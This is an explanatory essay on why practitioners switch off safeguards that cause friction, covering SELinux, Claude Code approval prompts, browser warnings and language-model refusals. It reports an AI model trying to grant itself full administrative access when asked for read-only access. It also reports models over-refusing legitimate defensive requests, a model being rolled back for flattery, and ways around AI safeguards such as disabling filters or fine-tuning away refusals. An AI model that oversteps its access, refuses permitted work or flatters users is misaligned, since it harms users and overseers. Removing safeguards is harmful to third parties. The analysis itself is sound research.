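# Why practitioners switch off safeguards that get in their way, from SELinux to uncensored AI models

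## What does it mean to disable a safeguard because of friction?

Most computer systems contain controls that block, warn about or limit certain actions to prevent harm. These controls sometimes stop harmless work too, and the people who run the systems sometimes respond by switching the controls off. System administrators did this long before chatbots existed. Some users of AI language models, programs that read and write text, now respond to unwanted refusals in ways that look much the same.

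An administrator might want to keep a website's files in /srv/myweb instead of the usual /var/www/html. The machine runs SELinux, a Linux access-control system that blocks any action its policy does not permit, even if ordinary file permissions would allow it. Files created under /srv inherit a general-purpose label, and the policy does not let the web server read files with that label, so the site fails. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials*, part of the manual for the company's Linux distribution, gives a two-command fix. The first command records that the directory holds web content, and the second applies the new label to the files. Switching SELinux off would also get the site working.

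In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from a break-in and work out what the intruder had done. The log contained real attack commands, and the commercial providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The team instead ran the analysis with another model on its own machines (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

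The administrator and the responder both had legitimate work to do, but a control blocked each of them and a workaround was readily available. It is harder to say how similar the two cases are beyond that.

### Safeguards, friction and wrongful blocks

A safeguard is a control that blocks, warns about or limits an action to prevent harm. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines safeguards more narrowly, as measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system. SELinux fits both definitions, but a language model's refusal to help write malware fits only the broader one, because the computers at risk belong to somebody else.

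A practitioner is someone who builds, configures or operates a system and can change its safeguards, such as an administrator or developer. The practitioner starts from the safety default, which is the protective setting a product has before anyone changes it.

Friction is the time, effort and lost function that a safeguard imposes on someone doing legitimate work. The computer scientist Angela Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, traces it to a conflict between people's main task and a security task. The security mechanism prevents or delays their work, and they have to resolve the conflict themselves. The burdens Sasse lists include physical and mental effort, failure, delay and having to start again. These can be large, for example half an hour a day spent logging in.

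A wrongful block is a false positive in which a safeguard stops a legitimate action. In AI systems, this is called over-refusal, where a model or its filter declines a legitimate request. The website and the attack log are both examples of wrongful blocks. Friction is broader, since even a login screen that never makes a mistake takes time.

A practitioner disables a safeguard because of friction if they would have left it on had it been less trouble to work with. A count of disabled safeguards cannot establish that motive. People also disable safeguards because they are following an installation guide, because they never saw the point of them, or because they want to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

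### Four responses

Friction can push people to respond in four ways that reduce protection. They can switch the safeguard off, weaken it while keeping it nominally on, approve its requests without reading them, or leave it in place and move the work to a product with a weaker safeguard or none (substitution).

Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, have switched off its safeguards, weakened them and approved its requests blindly. Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer. Its original default was to ask the user before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users could turn off all of those prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started that way, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Other users kept the prompts but wrote exemptions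 so broad that few actions still required approval. For example, a rule that allows every Python command also allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting files.

When prompts appeared, users approved 97% of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. But when Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command during a coding session, only 13.6% stopped it. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Some of the quarter of sessions without prompts may have run in sealed-off test environments, where developers have good reason to turn prompts off.

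Hugging Face's log analysis is a case of substitution. The providers' filters did not change for any other customer, and Hugging Face did the work where those filters did not apply.

Some of these responses are much easier to count than others because they leave different traces. A control that somebody has switched off shows up in the system's settings. A weakened control shows up only if an inspector reads the exemptions, and sometimes not even then. Sasse mentions office workers who used mouse-jigglers, devices that keep the pointer moving so that the screen never locks, even though the laptop's settings look correct. Blind approval looks the same as careful approval. Substitution may leave no trace on the original product except that the customer uses it less.

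Two other reactions fall outside the four. Some people leave the safeguard on and give up the work it hinders. Sasse's examples include employees who stop answering email from home or decline a company laptop, and a survey of disabled controls would miss them. Others make a scoped exception, which permits one blocked action and leaves the rest of the safeguard working. The administrator who relabels the website's directory, for example, has not disabled SELinux, because it still restricts the web server everywhere else.

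### Who feels the friction and who bears the harm

The person deciding whether to keep a safeguard usually feels all of its friction immediately. The harm the safeguard prevents may never happen, and if it does, it often falls on someone else. The security engineer Ross Anderson wrote in *The Threat* that "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break."

Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) describes the evidence that first drew economists to the subject. American banks were generally liable for card fraud, so when a customer disputed a transaction, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could mostly get away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently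 because their staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously and so grew careless.

The same review discusses the economist Hal Varian's question of why people spent so little on antivirus software around 2000. A sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping a hard disk. But the typical virus of the time used the infected computer to attack a company's website, and the owner had much less reason to pay to prevent that. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on the internet to air pollution, because the people who connect them do not bear the full consequences.

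An administrator who turns off an access control is in a similar position if the data on the server belong to customers. The same is true of a developer who deletes rows from an employer's database by approving an action without reading it, although the developer may lose their job over it. The people who impose a safeguard also seldom lose the time it takes, and Sasse quotes a complaint by the researcher Cormac Herley that "security people value users' time at zero." A control can therefore be too burdensome for the people who live with it and still seem like no burden to the people who chose it. A practitioner who removes such a control may be acting selfishly or correcting a bad design, and the removal looks the same either way.

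### Language models and their safeguards

A language model consists mainly of parameters, also called weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns one piece of text into another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers feed the model enormous quantities of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters when the output is wrong.

Developers use examples and feedback to train AI models to refuse requests for dangerous help. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. Many providers also add a guardrail classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and can block a request regardless of how the model would have responded.

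An administrator blocked by SELinux can read the logged denial and amend the line of policy behind it, but trained refusal contains no rule to look up, so a user can only reword the request without knowing whether that will help. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tried to predict which requests from a student cyber-defence competition three language models would refuse. A statistical predictor working from a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor given only whether the request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. The refusals seem to follow a blurred boundary around whatever resembles harmful material, though the researchers leave open what exactly that boundary represents.

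The user's other options depend on who runs the model. A hosted model is run by its provider, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. An open-weight model is one whose parameters others can download, run and alter. It may come with a guardrail classifier, but Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Trained refusals take more effort to remove. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected data, can erode them, sometimes unintentionally, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

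Customers of a hosted model cannot turn off its safeguards. The closest they can come is to use a different model. The replacement does not have to be an uncensored model, meaning one that somebody has altered or trained so that it seldom refuses. Hugging Face used an ordinary open-weight model, which keeps whatever refusals its developer trained into it.

### Mistaken and intended blocks

A wrongful block is a defect in which the safeguard stops something it has no good reason to stop. A more accurate safeguard would remove the friction and keep the protection. The mislabelled web directory is a clear example.

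Other friction arises because the safeguard works as intended. Anthropic describes an incident in which one of its staff asked Claude, its AI model, to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check blocked the attempt. The block delayed a legitimate task, but it was correct, and a more accurate check would also have blocked the attempt. Loosening the check would have removed the protection along with the friction, even though there was still a safer way to do the task.

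The two kinds of block can be hard to tell apart. Red Hat warns in its manual that SELinux may deny access that it should allow, for example when a new version of a database does something the policy's writers had not foreseen, but also that an application asking for major privileges may be under an attacker's control. Both cases produce a denial in the log, so Red Hat has good reason to advise against starting with the tool that turns logged denials into new permissions.

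The problem is harder with language models because the right answer to a request can depend on who is asking. A defender who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart needs the same explanation an attacker would want, and the model cannot check which one it is answering. Stating a defensive purpose does not necessarily help. In the competition data of Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, against 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove those claims, refusals fell to 13.7%. The three models date from 2024, so the percentages may no longer hold, but there is still reason for suspicion because attackers also claim to be security researchers.

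A developer may even knowingly accept some wrongful blocks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how far a request would advance an attack, and how much damage could follow, against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users make it. Any line drawn this way will block some honest people, and for them the refusal is still wrongful, whatever the developer's reasons.

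Making safeguards more accurate should keep more of them switched on if practitioners mostly abandon controls that make mistakes, but not if they abandon controls that work as intended because even correct interruptions disrupt their work too much. Friction is a burden on legitimate work, so someone who removes a model's refusals to get help with a crime is not disabling a safeguard because of friction.

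### Where the comparison could fail

Security controls and AI refusals may protect different people. Turning off SELinux exposes the server's owner and the people whose data is on the server. Removing a model's refusals mostly exposes strangers, and the user gives up little or nothing. If self-interest is part of why people keep safeguards on, it should take less friction to make them remove refusals than to make them turn off an access control. The difference is one of degree, because a hijacked server can also be used to attack third parties, as in Varian's virus example.

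The harms may differ as well. The damage an intruder can do with one web server depends largely on what that server holds and connects to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks and help with biological and chemical weapons among the risks of general-purpose AI, and notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out that the models might help novices with such weapons. A rate of wrongful blocks that no administrator would tolerate on a web server might be reasonable for questions about pathogens, but it would be much harder to defend for questions about log files.

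Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. An administrator who switches SELinux off can switch it on again, but that won't recover anything an intruder took in the meantime. Providers of hosted models can also reverse a change. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once copies are in circulation, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of such models as a shared international concern partly because of this. Although the release can't be undone, a team that moves one job to an open-weight model can go back to its hosted one the next morning.

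## How often was SELinux really switched off, and why?

SELinux has long had a reputation as the safeguard that Linux administrators turn off first. "Nobody I know enables SELinux," Pádraig Brady wrote in July 2010 on the developers' mailing list of Fedora, a free Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors. Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, replied that Fedora's survey showed SELinux enabled on 68.9% of machines. To weigh these statements, we need to know what the survey counted and what an administrator gains by switching SELinux off.

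### How SELinux decides what to allow

Ordinary Linux file permissions depend on who is running a program, so an intruder who takes over a web server can open any file that the server's account can. SELinux adds a second check based on what the program is. It checks only requests that ordinary permissions have allowed, according to SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics* (2026), part of the manual for another commercial Linux distribution.

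The second check relies on labels, which every process and file has. The most important part of a label is the type. A running web server has the type `httpd_t`, and the file that holds users' scrambled passwords has the type `shadow_t`. The policy is a long list of rules, each of which names a type of process, a type of object and the actions that the process may perform on the object. For example, one rule lets the program for changing passwords (`passwd_t`) write to `shadow_t` files. SELinux refuses any action that no rule allows, so an intruder inside the web server can't read the password file unless somebody wrote a rule that lets web servers read it.

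SELinux denies anything its policy doesn't allow, so the policy's writers have to foresee every legitimate thing a program might do. The standard "targeted" policy makes this easier by restricting mainly long-running services and programs that face the network. Most programs that a desktop user starts run without SELinux restrictions. Even for the services it covers, SUSE expects the policy to fit only common uses in their default configuration, and tells administrators to adjust it if they use custom network ports or unusual directories.

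SELinux has three states. In enforcing mode, it blocks and logs violations. In permissive mode, it only logs them, but the policy stays loaded and files keep their labels. When SELinux is disabled, the system loads no policy, logs no violations and doesn't label new files.

### One blocked website, two ways out

The mislabelled web directory shows how much each remedy requires of the administrator. In SUSE's version of the example, the administrator has moved a site from the default `/srv/www` to `/srv/wwwcustom`. The log records that SELinux blocked a process of type `httpd_t` from reading the attributes of `index.html`, which has the general-purpose type `var_t`.

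To make the narrow repair, the administrator first has to suspect SELinux and not the ordinary permissions, then search the audit log for the denial. They have to recognise that the policy is fine and the file's type is wrong. They also need the name of the right type, which they can find in the manual page for the web server's policy or by looking up the label of the default directory. After that they type two commands:

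```
semanage fcontext -a -t httpd_sys_content_t "/srv/wwwcustom(/.*)?"
restorecon -Rv /srv/wwwcustom
```

The alternative is to run `setenforce 0`, which puts the whole machine into permissive mode, and the site works immediately. SELinux also stops enforcing its policy on every other service on the machine. The administrator needs the right to run the command but doesn't need to know about labels, types or logs. The change lasts until the next restart, and editing one line of a configuration file makes it permanent.

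Two commands take hardly more typing than one, so most of the difficulty is in the diagnosis. SUSE's troubleshooting instructions begin with `setenforce 0`, because the quickest way to find out whether SELinux is responsible is to stop enforcing and try again. The administrator should then return to enforcing mode, read the log and fix the label. But by then the website already works, so the remaining steps bring a hurried administrator no visible reward. SUSE marks the return to enforcing mode as important, but nothing stops working if the administrator forgets.

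An administrator can instead make only the web server's type permissive, so that SELinux stops blocking the web server but still restricts everything else. SUSE recommends this over switching the whole system to permissive mode while investigating a fault, but the administrator has to know that types exist and look up the right one.

Disabling SELinux altogether is harder to undo than switching it to permissive mode. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* warns that a machine with unlabelled files may fail to start if it goes straight back to enforcing mode. The administrator has to start it in permissive mode, check for denials, schedule a relabelling of the whole file system and restart before enforcing again. Someone who disabled SELinux to get past a temporary problem may therefore leave it off for years, and a survey would still count SELinux as disabled on that machine long after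 the problem had gone.

### What the Fedora survey counted

Most of the numbers that circulated in SELinux's early years came from smolt, a program that sent a description of a Fedora user's computer to the project if the user agreed. In February 2008, the SELinux developer James Morris posted smolt's first results on whether SELinux was enabled. *SELinux smolt stats* (Morris, 2008) reported that it was enabled on 162,262 of 347,347 registered hosts, or 46.7%. One reader concluded that more people disliked SELinux than liked it.

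Morris had already questioned the table in the same message, because Fedora had collected the setting only since Fedora 8 but the total included machines running much older releases. Walsh (2008), also in *SELinux smolt stats*, explained that the survey software recorded a machine as disabled whenever it had no information. Most of the machines in the "disabled" row had never reported a setting.

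Morris's first attempt at a correction doesn't work either. He counted 136,719 hosts on Fedora 8 and neighbouring development versions, and asked whether the true share was at least 74%. That percentage matches 136,719 divided by the 185,085 hosts in the "disabled" row, which isn't a meaningful share. The table also contained more enabled hosts than Morris thought could have reported the setting, so either some machines outside his group reported it or the counts by release were wrong.

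Morris got more useful figures from a direct query limited to Fedora 8 hosts, 94% of which had SELinux enabled, though he added that he wasn't sure what the numbers meant. A month later, in the same *SELinux smolt stats* discussion, Stephen Smalley (2008) was still asking the survey's developers to drop the older releases. Smalley, who worked on SELinux at the US National Security Agency, its original developer, called the public page "essentially useless in its current form."

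Even a correct count of machines with SELinux enabled would not have shown how many were enforcing its policy. In permissive mode, SELinux is enabled but blocks nothing, and Morris confirmed that "enabled" in the survey did not imply enforcing. A machine whose administrator had typed `setenforce 0` and forgotten about it would still have counted as enabled.

The survey later reported the modes separately. *SElinux on upgraded machines* (Chuck Anderson, 2008) reproduces the table from December 2008, when it covered about 175,000 hosts. SELinux was enabled on 85.5% of them and enforcing on 75.7%. Another 3.1% were permissive, 9.9% were disabled and 3.1% did not have SELinux installed. The remaining 8.2% were listed as "targeted", which is a policy rather than a mode. If all of those machines were enforcing, the enforcing share rises to about 84%. Roughly 16% to 24% of the reporting machines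 therefore had no enforcement, a large share for a safety default but still a clear minority.

By July 2010 the enabled share had apparently fallen to 68.9%, the figure Sundaram cited. But in the same discussion Gaudreault (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, noted that the survey listed 18.7% of hosts as "Unknown". If the survey was still counting those hosts as not enabled, SELinux was on in about 85% of the hosts with a known setting, almost exactly the December 2008 figure. The same recording problem may therefore explain the apparent fall.

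### Who was missing from the survey

These percentages don't describe Fedora users in general, because people chose whether to take part in the smolt survey. Nemoy, who worked on the survey, estimated in *SELinux smolt stats* (2008) that it covered about 10% of Fedora use. Farris (2008), in *SELinux removed from desktop cd spin?*, used smolt's data to argue that the typical Fedora machine was a desktop, until another developer pointed out that the survey missed most automated installations. Organisations install servers that way, so the survey probably had the least data on servers, where SELinux was most likely to get in someone's way because they run the services that the targeted policy restricts.

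Moix (2008), in *Fedora 8 most popular (then 7?)*, believed that a machine's profile never changed after its first submission. If he was right, the survey mostly recorded the setting soon after installation, when the safety default was still in place and SELinux had not yet wrongly blocked the user. Fedora 8 was also only about three months old when Morris obtained his 94%, so that figure is better evidence of the installer's default than of how much trouble users would tolerate.

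The opposite error is also possible. One contributor to the February 2008 discussion suggested that some people had disabled SELinux in an earlier release and never found time for the full file-system scan needed to turn it back on. Their machines would count against the current version even if it would have given them no trouble.

Nobody appears to have published a sound count since. In 2012 a user of CentOS, a free distribution built from Red Hat's code, asked on its mailing list for statistics from production systems. The replies included advice, a request for a different statistic and one administrator's account of his own machines. Command Linux's *SELinux And AppArmor Adoption Statistics 2026* gives an adoption figure of 55.6% for business systems in 2025. That figure can't be used to estimate how many people switched SELinux off, because it combines SELinux with AppArmor, a different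 access-control system, and the page attributes it to "aggregated industry data" without explaining how the data was collected.

### What administrators complained about

People who switched SELinux off have explained why, but nobody has counted how common each reason is. In *Why it's time to stop setting SELinux to Permissive or Disabled*, the technology writer Jack Wallen (2021) admits that he did this for a long time because SELinux kept blocking things he needed to work, and he couldn't keep giving time to a security system when he had other tasks waiting. He now tells administrators to keep SELinux enforcing on production machines, though he concedes that it is hard to configure and easy to disable.

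Past trouble with SELinux seems to have made some administrators quick to blame it and switch it off, even when it wasn't blocking anything. Webster (2007), in *With RHEL 5, Red Hat goes to bat for SELinux*, relayed a data-centre manager's view that "Is SELinux turned on?" had become an administrator's first question when anything broke. The manager, Klein, kept it off and would not reconsider until he had moved to the next major release. Zeff (2012), in *Cargo Cult sysadmining*, described several cases in which people disabled SELinux because a program was crashing, although SELinux had issued no alerts, and then wondered why the program still crashed.

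Other administrators had little choice. Broadcom's *Feature Request*, a support note for data-leak prevention software, reports that the product did not support SELinux and that the company has filed a request to add it. A customer who wanted the product on an SELinux machine would have had to weaken one safeguard to install another. In *selinux on/off percentage*, Peltier (2012), who managed computers in a research environment, describes leaving SELinux off on desktops but running it in enforcing mode on almost all his servers. The exceptions were one or perhaps two servers whose old code would have taken months to understand. An interviewer could have counted him as disabling SELinux or enforcing it, depending on which machine they asked about.

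SELinux's defenders answered the complaints in two ways. Brady had said that he always disabled it because of hundreds of errors and a huge loss of speed. Gaudreault replied that hundreds of errors pointed to a labelling fault that a relabel would fix, that he had reported no more than 20 to 30 denials himself in almost a year, and that the slowdown was about 5 to 7%. He may have been right, but his answer left users to diagnose the problem themselves. Years earlier, Smalley (2006), in *SElinux*, had called disabling SELinux a legitimate option and told its supporters to make it easier to use "rather than blame those who are disabling it." He wanted to do this by building better tools and languages on top of the underlying mechanism, without simplifying the mechanism itself.

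Brady also identified a feedback loop, which he called a catch-22. Developers who disable SELinux don't notice when their own packages conflict with it. Their users then run into the conflicts and have a reason to disable it too. Sundaram thought the remedy was for maintainers to test their packages in enforcing mode, and said that those who didn't weren't doing a good job.

That discipline proved difficult even at Red Hat. In *The SELinux problem that cast months-long shadow*, Horky (2025) describes changing the tool that reports the condition of customers' machines to the company. The tool had been creating an unwanted directory, so he made it use a temporary one. SELinux gave that directory a label that the signature-checking program had no permission to write to, and in February 2024 the tool began to crash on customers' machines. Neither the manual nor the automated tests had checked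 for SELinux denials. Engineers released a fix within two days, but the affected machines could not receive it because they had stopped updating the tool.

Horky's team did not know how many customers or systems the fault had reached, and staff met daily for three weeks to deal with the consequences. The final fix was to create the temporary directory somewhere the signature program could write, so this was the same kind of problem as the web-directory one. The fault affected only machines with SELinux enabled, so customers who had switched it off avoided it. Horky drew the opposite lesson to Klein's, and now urges developers to build and test with SELinux on and to automate the search for denials.

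### How hard is it to write a policy?

In the CentOS discussion, Mikesell (2012, *selinux on/off percentage*) asked whether anyone had measured the time administrators spend learning and implementing SELinux. There was one relevant laboratory experiment, reported in *Empowering end users to confine their own applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011). The researchers recruited 46 people, mostly IT students and members of Linux and security groups, and analysed results from the 39 who finished. Each participant used SELinux, AppArmor and a new system called FBAC-LSM, in random order. AppArmor's rules refer to file paths, whereas SELinux's refer to labels. FBAC-LSM lets the user describe a program by its purpose, such as "web browser" or "game".

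With each system, participants tried to write policies for the Opera web browser and for a Tetris-like game that the researchers had modified to behave like a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a useful one. The researchers then checked whether a policy existed, whether it was in force, whether the program still ran, and how many sensitive files, network connections and commands the program could still use.

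| Result | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced a policy on the browser | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Enforced a policy and the browser still ran | 3 of 31 | 14 of 38 | 34 of 39 |
| Average time on both programs | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Sensitive resources left open, out of 52 | 43 | 30 | 14 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |

With SELinux, 21 of the 31 participants produced no browser policy, and three produced one but did not enforce it. The tool left new policies in permissive mode, so participants had to edit a text file and recompile the policy to enforce it. Some forgot, and several others were uncomfortable with the command line and stopped when the graphical part ended. Four of the seven enforced policies made the browser unusable. AppArmor's shorter time may not be an advantage, because the researchers saw some participants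 click "Allow" as fast as they could.

The comparison has weaknesses. One of the researchers had created FBAC-LSM, although participants did not know this. The SELinux results for the game are almost worthless, because an existing rule conflicted with any new policy and stopped 22 participants from succeeding. The command-line message about the conflict was so obscure that most participants missed it, as did the researchers during their set-up and pilot study. Seven more SELinux machines froze on starting, apparently because participants' own rules had locked the system out. Schreuders and colleagues left those machines out of the policy counts, and counting them as failures would have made SELinux's results even worse.

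The experiment also tested a harder job than most administrators face. Someone running an ordinary web server gets a finished policy from the vendor and may only need to correct a label. Writing a policy from scratch is closer to what a company does when it has its own software or a product that the vendor's policy doesn't cover. Nobody in the laboratory had to choose between keeping SELinux and meeting a deadline. Schreuders and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people will promptly disable a mechanism that breaks their programs.

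Experts working on real servers also found SELinux laborious. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency surveyed test subjects for a guideline on secure web servers, and concluded that applying SELinux takes a lot of work to study each application and adapt the standard policy. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), which reports this finding, describes a rival system that benefits if SELinux looks difficult, but the agency reached the conclusion itself.

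Some of the difficulty comes from fine-grained restriction in general, not from SELinux's labels. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers who had experience with Seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a program may make to the core of the operating system. Each had an hour to use it to restrict a simple 115-line monitoring program, and the researchers expected similar answers.

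Six developers produced a working sandbox, and no two sandboxes were alike. They permitted between 9 and 27 kinds of request and added between 19 and 298 lines of code. Two developers allowed everything the program had done while starting up, including launching other programs, which would have left an attacker many ways to do harm. One of those two had pasted a record of the program's activity into ChatGPT and asked it for the rules, and he took longer than anyone else who finished.

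Most of the developers chose not to make the restrictions as tight as they could. Only one limited the details of individual requests, and others explained that tighter rules would break whenever the program changed. They accepted weaker protection to avoid later problems, before the safeguard had blocked anyone. Alhindi and Hallett say that seven people are too few to generalise from. The study also concerns adding a safeguard, not removing one.

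*Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024), an earlier survey of software packages by the same researchers, suggests that simpler designs take developers less work. The package gmid needed 549 lines of code for Seccomp but only 96 for Pledge and Unveil, the coarser equivalents on the OpenBSD operating system. That is a single package, but the survey also found developers copying Seccomp rules from one project to another, probably to avoid writing their own.

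### Is the reputation deserved?

SELinux deserves its reputation for being difficult, at least when software or file layouts differ from what the policy's writers expected. Vendors have nevertheless kept it on. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 installs with SELinux in enforcing mode, and to disable it completely, an administrator has to add a boot setting and restart. Red Hat advises against this except in special cases, such as systems where speed matters more than security.

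SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16.0 also enforces SELinux by default. Earlier releases used AppArmor, which SUSE's former owner Novell had promoted as the easier choice, so the company has moved towards the system with the worse reputation. The one exception is machines that run SAP's business software, for which SUSE supplies a package that sets SELinux to permissive mode. SUSE's policy does not yet handle that workload, so the company has in effect made the same concession that administrators used to make for themselves.

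These defaults show what vendors are willing to ship and support, not what administrators do after installation. There is no good evidence that nearly everyone disables SELinux. The best available table, from December 2008, contradicts that claim for the Fedora users who volunteered their data, and there is no reliable figure for servers. Brady may still have been right about the people he knew, because experienced developers with unusual set-ups would have met more wrongful blocks than most users and knew how to turn SELinux off.

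## What happens when people are asked to approve too many things?

SELinux blocks forbidden actions automatically, but many other safeguards ask the user to decide. For example, a browser warns that a website may be an impostor, or a programming assistant displays a command and waits for approval. Clicking "proceed" every time has the same effect as switching the safeguard off. Whether that is careless depends on how many of the warnings are worth heeding, which can be very few even when the detector is very accurate.

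### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a company's network handles 100,000 connections in a day, and 10 of them are attacks. A detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. There are 99,990 harmless connections, so it raises about 100 false alarms. The security staff see about 110 warnings, and the share that are real is

10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%.

Only 1 in 10,000 connections is an attack, so ten out of every eleven warnings are false even though the detector classifies 99.9% of connections correctly. Most people expect a "99.9% accurate" detector to be right nearly every time it raises an alarm, because they overlook the base rate, which here is the share of all connections that are attacks. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

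Catching more attacks can't raise the share of warnings that are real above 9%, because the detector already catches them all. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would leave about 10 false alarms, and half the warnings would be real. If there were only one attack a day, about 1% of the original detector's warnings would be real.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small site with one security officer and assumed 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless events, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the lower error rate. The officer's confidence in the alarms therefore depends much more on the number of false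 ones than on the number of attacks caught. Axelsson expected the officer to learn to ignore all the alarms, but he knew of no experiments on the question in computer security.

Ignoring most warnings can be reasonable. If each of the 110 warnings in the first example takes ten minutes to investigate, the staff spend more than 18 hours finding 10 attacks, or 110 minutes per attack. If an average attack takes an hour to clean up, they would save time by not investigating any warnings, but if an attack could destroy the company's records, they should investigate every warning and hire help to do it.

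Warning fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings after repeated exposure, especially when most prove harmless. Someone with warning fatigue clicks "proceed" because they no longer take in what the warning says, whereas staff who click "proceed" because they have decided that investigation isn't worth ten minutes may be fully alert.

### Browser warnings in the laboratory

Researchers have studied certificate warnings more than any other browser warning. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website sends a certificate, a digital document meant to prove its identity. The browser checks that the certificate is current and was issued by an authority it trusts. The check fails if an attacker on the network is impersonating the site, but it also fails if the site's owner has let the certificate expire or signed it themselves. The browser usually can't tell these cases apart, so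 it displays a warning and lets the user decide whether to continue.

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people in a laboratory to look up information online and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. On a bank's website, 90% of Firefox 2 users and 90% of Internet Explorer 7 users clicked through the warning, compared with 55% of Firefox 3 users. On a university library's website, the figures were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. Fewer than half of the 409 people in an accompanying online survey had said they would continue.

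Results like these persuaded many security researchers that users ignore every warning, although participants ignored Firefox 3's warning much less often, which already suggested that design mattered. Some participants found Firefox's warning so hard to get past that they asked to use a different browser, a small-scale example of substitution.

The laboratory probably made people look more careless than they were. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews two experiments that suggest this. When another team repeated the Sunshine study, 46% of its participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 banking experiment, some participants played a role with an invented password, so they had nothing to lose to an attacker. Overall, 53% of participants clicked through, but only 36% of those using their own passwords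 did.

### What people did on their own computers

Akhawe and Felt studied browser warnings outside the laboratory, using anonymous usage reports that some Firefox and Chrome users agree to send to the browsers' makers. They counted how often users continued past a warning, across more than 25 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. These included warnings about sites that distribute malware and about phishing sites, which trick people into handing over passwords.

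| Users who continued past the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at five of the six kinds of warning. People heeded the more reliable warnings more often, roughly as we would expect from the base rates, though the warnings also differed in appearance and wording. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a list that was almost always right, whereas certificate warnings were often false. Sunshine and colleagues had found misconfigurations that would cause a false warning on 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites.

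The participants were volunteers, and the Firefox certificate figure is based on only about 11,000 warnings seen by users of pre-release versions. Still, the gap between 33% and 70% is too large to dismiss, and both browsers warned about the same kinds of certificate fault.

Part of the gap comes from how each browser handled repeat visits. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, which is a scoped exception. Chrome displayed the warning again every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and continues past one, for a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person taking the same risks sees ten warnings and continues past nine, for a rate of 90%.

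Chrome also blocked connections to certain important sites, such as PayPal, if their certificates failed the check. Users couldn't click through those warnings, so the study left them out, though they may be the warnings people would have heeded most. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

Chrome's repeated warnings may also have made people less attentive. The three most common certificate problems follow a pattern that fits warning fatigue.

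| Certificate problem in Chrome | Share of certificate warnings | Users who continued | Time by which users had dealt with about half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Name does not match | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People clicked through certificate warnings faster and more often when the problem was a more common one. They may have grown used to seeing warnings, but the difference may also come from the problems themselves. A site whose certificate has an untrusted issuer shows the warning on every visit, so a regular visitor already knows what to do. An expired certificate appears on a site that worked normally before, and the surprise may make people stop. The study compared different problems and did not follow individual users as they saw more warnings, so it can't separate these explanations.

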